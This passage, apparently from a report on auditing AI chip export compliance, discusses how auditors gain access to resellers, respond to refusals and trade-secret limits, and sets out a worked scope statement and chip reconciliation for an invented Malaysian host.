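The review is more useful for showing what is missing. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents refer to an established standard or certification. Audits of general-purpose AI usually separated the model supplier's risks from those of the company using the model, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace problems between them. Davis and colleagues also warn that sharing the work among people who aren't independent weakens an audit. Each participant can assume that another is in charge, which is the problem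 the lead auditor in a group audit is there to prevent.

### Getting access to a company that isn't the client

An auditor hired by a host has no automatic right to enter a reseller's office or read its files, so that right must come from another source.

| Source of access | Example | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | A supplier sells chips only if its auditor may see the files of the host's resellers | At the first reseller that hasn't accepted the clause |
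| Licence condition | An export licence requires the exporter to collect the buyer's customer checks | At companies that need no licence, and often once the chips have arrived |
| Market access rule | A company without a current assessment can't win a defence contract | At companies that can sell elsewhere |
| Government power | A regulator or court orders a company to produce its records | Usually at the border, unless the other government agrees |

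A contract is the most flexible of these, but vague wording weakens it. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" leaves the reseller free to offer an interview when the auditor needs daily logs. The clause should name the records, the sites and the notice period, require the reseller to keep records after the rental ends, and let the host suspend the rental if the reseller refuses. The IAASB suggests that the terms of a group audit let the lead auditor work at a component or send a local auditor there, and allow the auditors to communicate as freely as the law permits.

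Governments have powers over companies that would never sign such a clause, but officials normally use those powers for their own investigations and can't always share what they find with a private auditor. Governments can also reduce the burden by accepting the same audit, so that a host with customers in five countries goes through one thorough audit instead of five. Davis and colleagues cite the Medical Device Single Audit Program, through which regulators get full access to the systems under audit.

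### Refusal, secrecy laws and trade secrets

An auditor's response to a refusal should depend partly on who is refusing. Under the IAASB's standard, if the client's managers impose a restriction so serious that the auditor could not give an opinion, the auditor must turn down a new job or withdraw from an existing one. If withdrawal isn't possible, the auditor does whatever work is possible and then formally declines to give an opinion. The restriction may also be a reason to doubt the managers' other answers.

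If the reseller refuses against the host's wishes, the host can press it to cooperate, and the auditor can look for the evidence elsewhere. If the auditor still cannot find out who owns the reseller's customers, it should report the range of possible results. For the host with 2,000 chips, that range would be 7.9 million to 12.7 million TPP. The legal threshold falls within this range, so the auditor could not confirm that the host had complied.

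Some companies refuse because the law requires them to. The IAASB notes that local law may prevent an auditor from sending documents abroad. The lead auditor may be able to travel there to read them, or the local auditor may be allowed to send only conclusions. Conclusions alone are weaker evidence, since the lead auditor can't check how the local auditor reached them.

The prospect of losing access to a valuable market can persuade a government to allow foreign inspections. For years, Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from fully examining audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Under an American law of 2020, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, companies that used these audit firms would be barred from American stock exchanges if this lasted three years. In 2022 the two governments reached an agreement, and the inspectors were able to do their work in Hong Kong.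 The same pressure would be less effective for chip audits if the companies concerned could rent computing power at home.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because an auditor can often test a claim without taking the secret out of the company. Suppose a reseller won't give its customers' names to the host's auditor. The reseller's auditor could check who owns each customer, replace the customer's name with a code, and pass on only the codes, the owners' countries and the chip counts. The host's auditor could then compare the counts with the host's logs. This works only if the host's auditor can review how the other auditor checked ownership, and if the reseller and the host have agreed in writing to the exchange. Davis and colleagues point out that many industries with intellectual property to protect still let auditors in.

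### A scope statement for one host

Our Malaysian host bought 200 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, from a distributor. In this version of the example, it rents 50 of them to a compute reseller and 20 to a deployer, the bank with the chatbot. The dates and counts below are invented.

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | From 1 January to 30 June 2027, companies from restricted countries never had access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP on the host's chips, counting access through resellers. The host can account for every chip it bought. |
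| Sites | Every site from which the host can serve these customers |
| Lead auditor | One named person, who answers for the whole opinion |
| Examined directly | **Host:** customer files, payments, daily logs and network plans. **Reseller:** customer files, payments and allocation logs, under the audit clause in its rental contract. **Bank:** its ownership, and whether it lets anyone else use its chips. **Distributor:** its sales to this host. |
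| Covered by another's report | **Data-centre owner:** entry controls, if its SOC 2 report covers the same six months. **Screening firm:** routine ownership checks, with the lead auditor testing ten customers whose parents are in countries with closed registers. |
| Excluded, and why | **Developer of the bank's model, and the chatbot's behaviour:** they concern a different claim. **The bank's customers:** they can't control the chips. **Smelters, foundry and cable factory:** their records don't show who uses the chips. **Other hosts:** the auditor has no right of access, so the opinion doesn't cover chips that the same customers rent elsewhere. |
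| If a party refuses access | The lead auditor treats its unidentified users as restricted, reports the range of possible results and qualifies or withholds the opinion if the range crosses the threshold. |

The lead auditor matches the distributor's sales with the host's chips by serial number, because the totals could still be equal if someone had replaced missing chips with older ones. The auditor also searches the host's payments for purchases from other sellers.

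| Chips | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered by the distributor | 1,600 | Distributor's own ledger |
| Returned for repair | −16 | Distributor's receipts |
| **Expected at the host** | **1,584** | |
| Rented to the reseller | 400 | Host's and reseller's logs |
| Rented to the bank | 160 | Host's logs, bank's invoices |
| Rented to other customers | 1,000 | Host's logs, customers' payments |
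| Spare, or used by the host's staff | 24 | Inspection, project records |
| **Found at the host** | **1,584** | |

The IAASB expects a lead auditor to change the plan when circumstances change, and to ask local auditors about relevant events after the audit period. The host must therefore tell the lead auditor within five working days if any of these events happens before the final report:

- The host opens a site or connects two existing ones.
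- The reseller or the bank changes owner, or the bank starts renting out spare chips.
- A customer moves to faster chips.
- A report that the lead auditor relied on expires, or its author withdraws it.
- Somebody finds a serial number that the host can't explain.
- BIS changes the threshold or clarifies whether separate customers share it.
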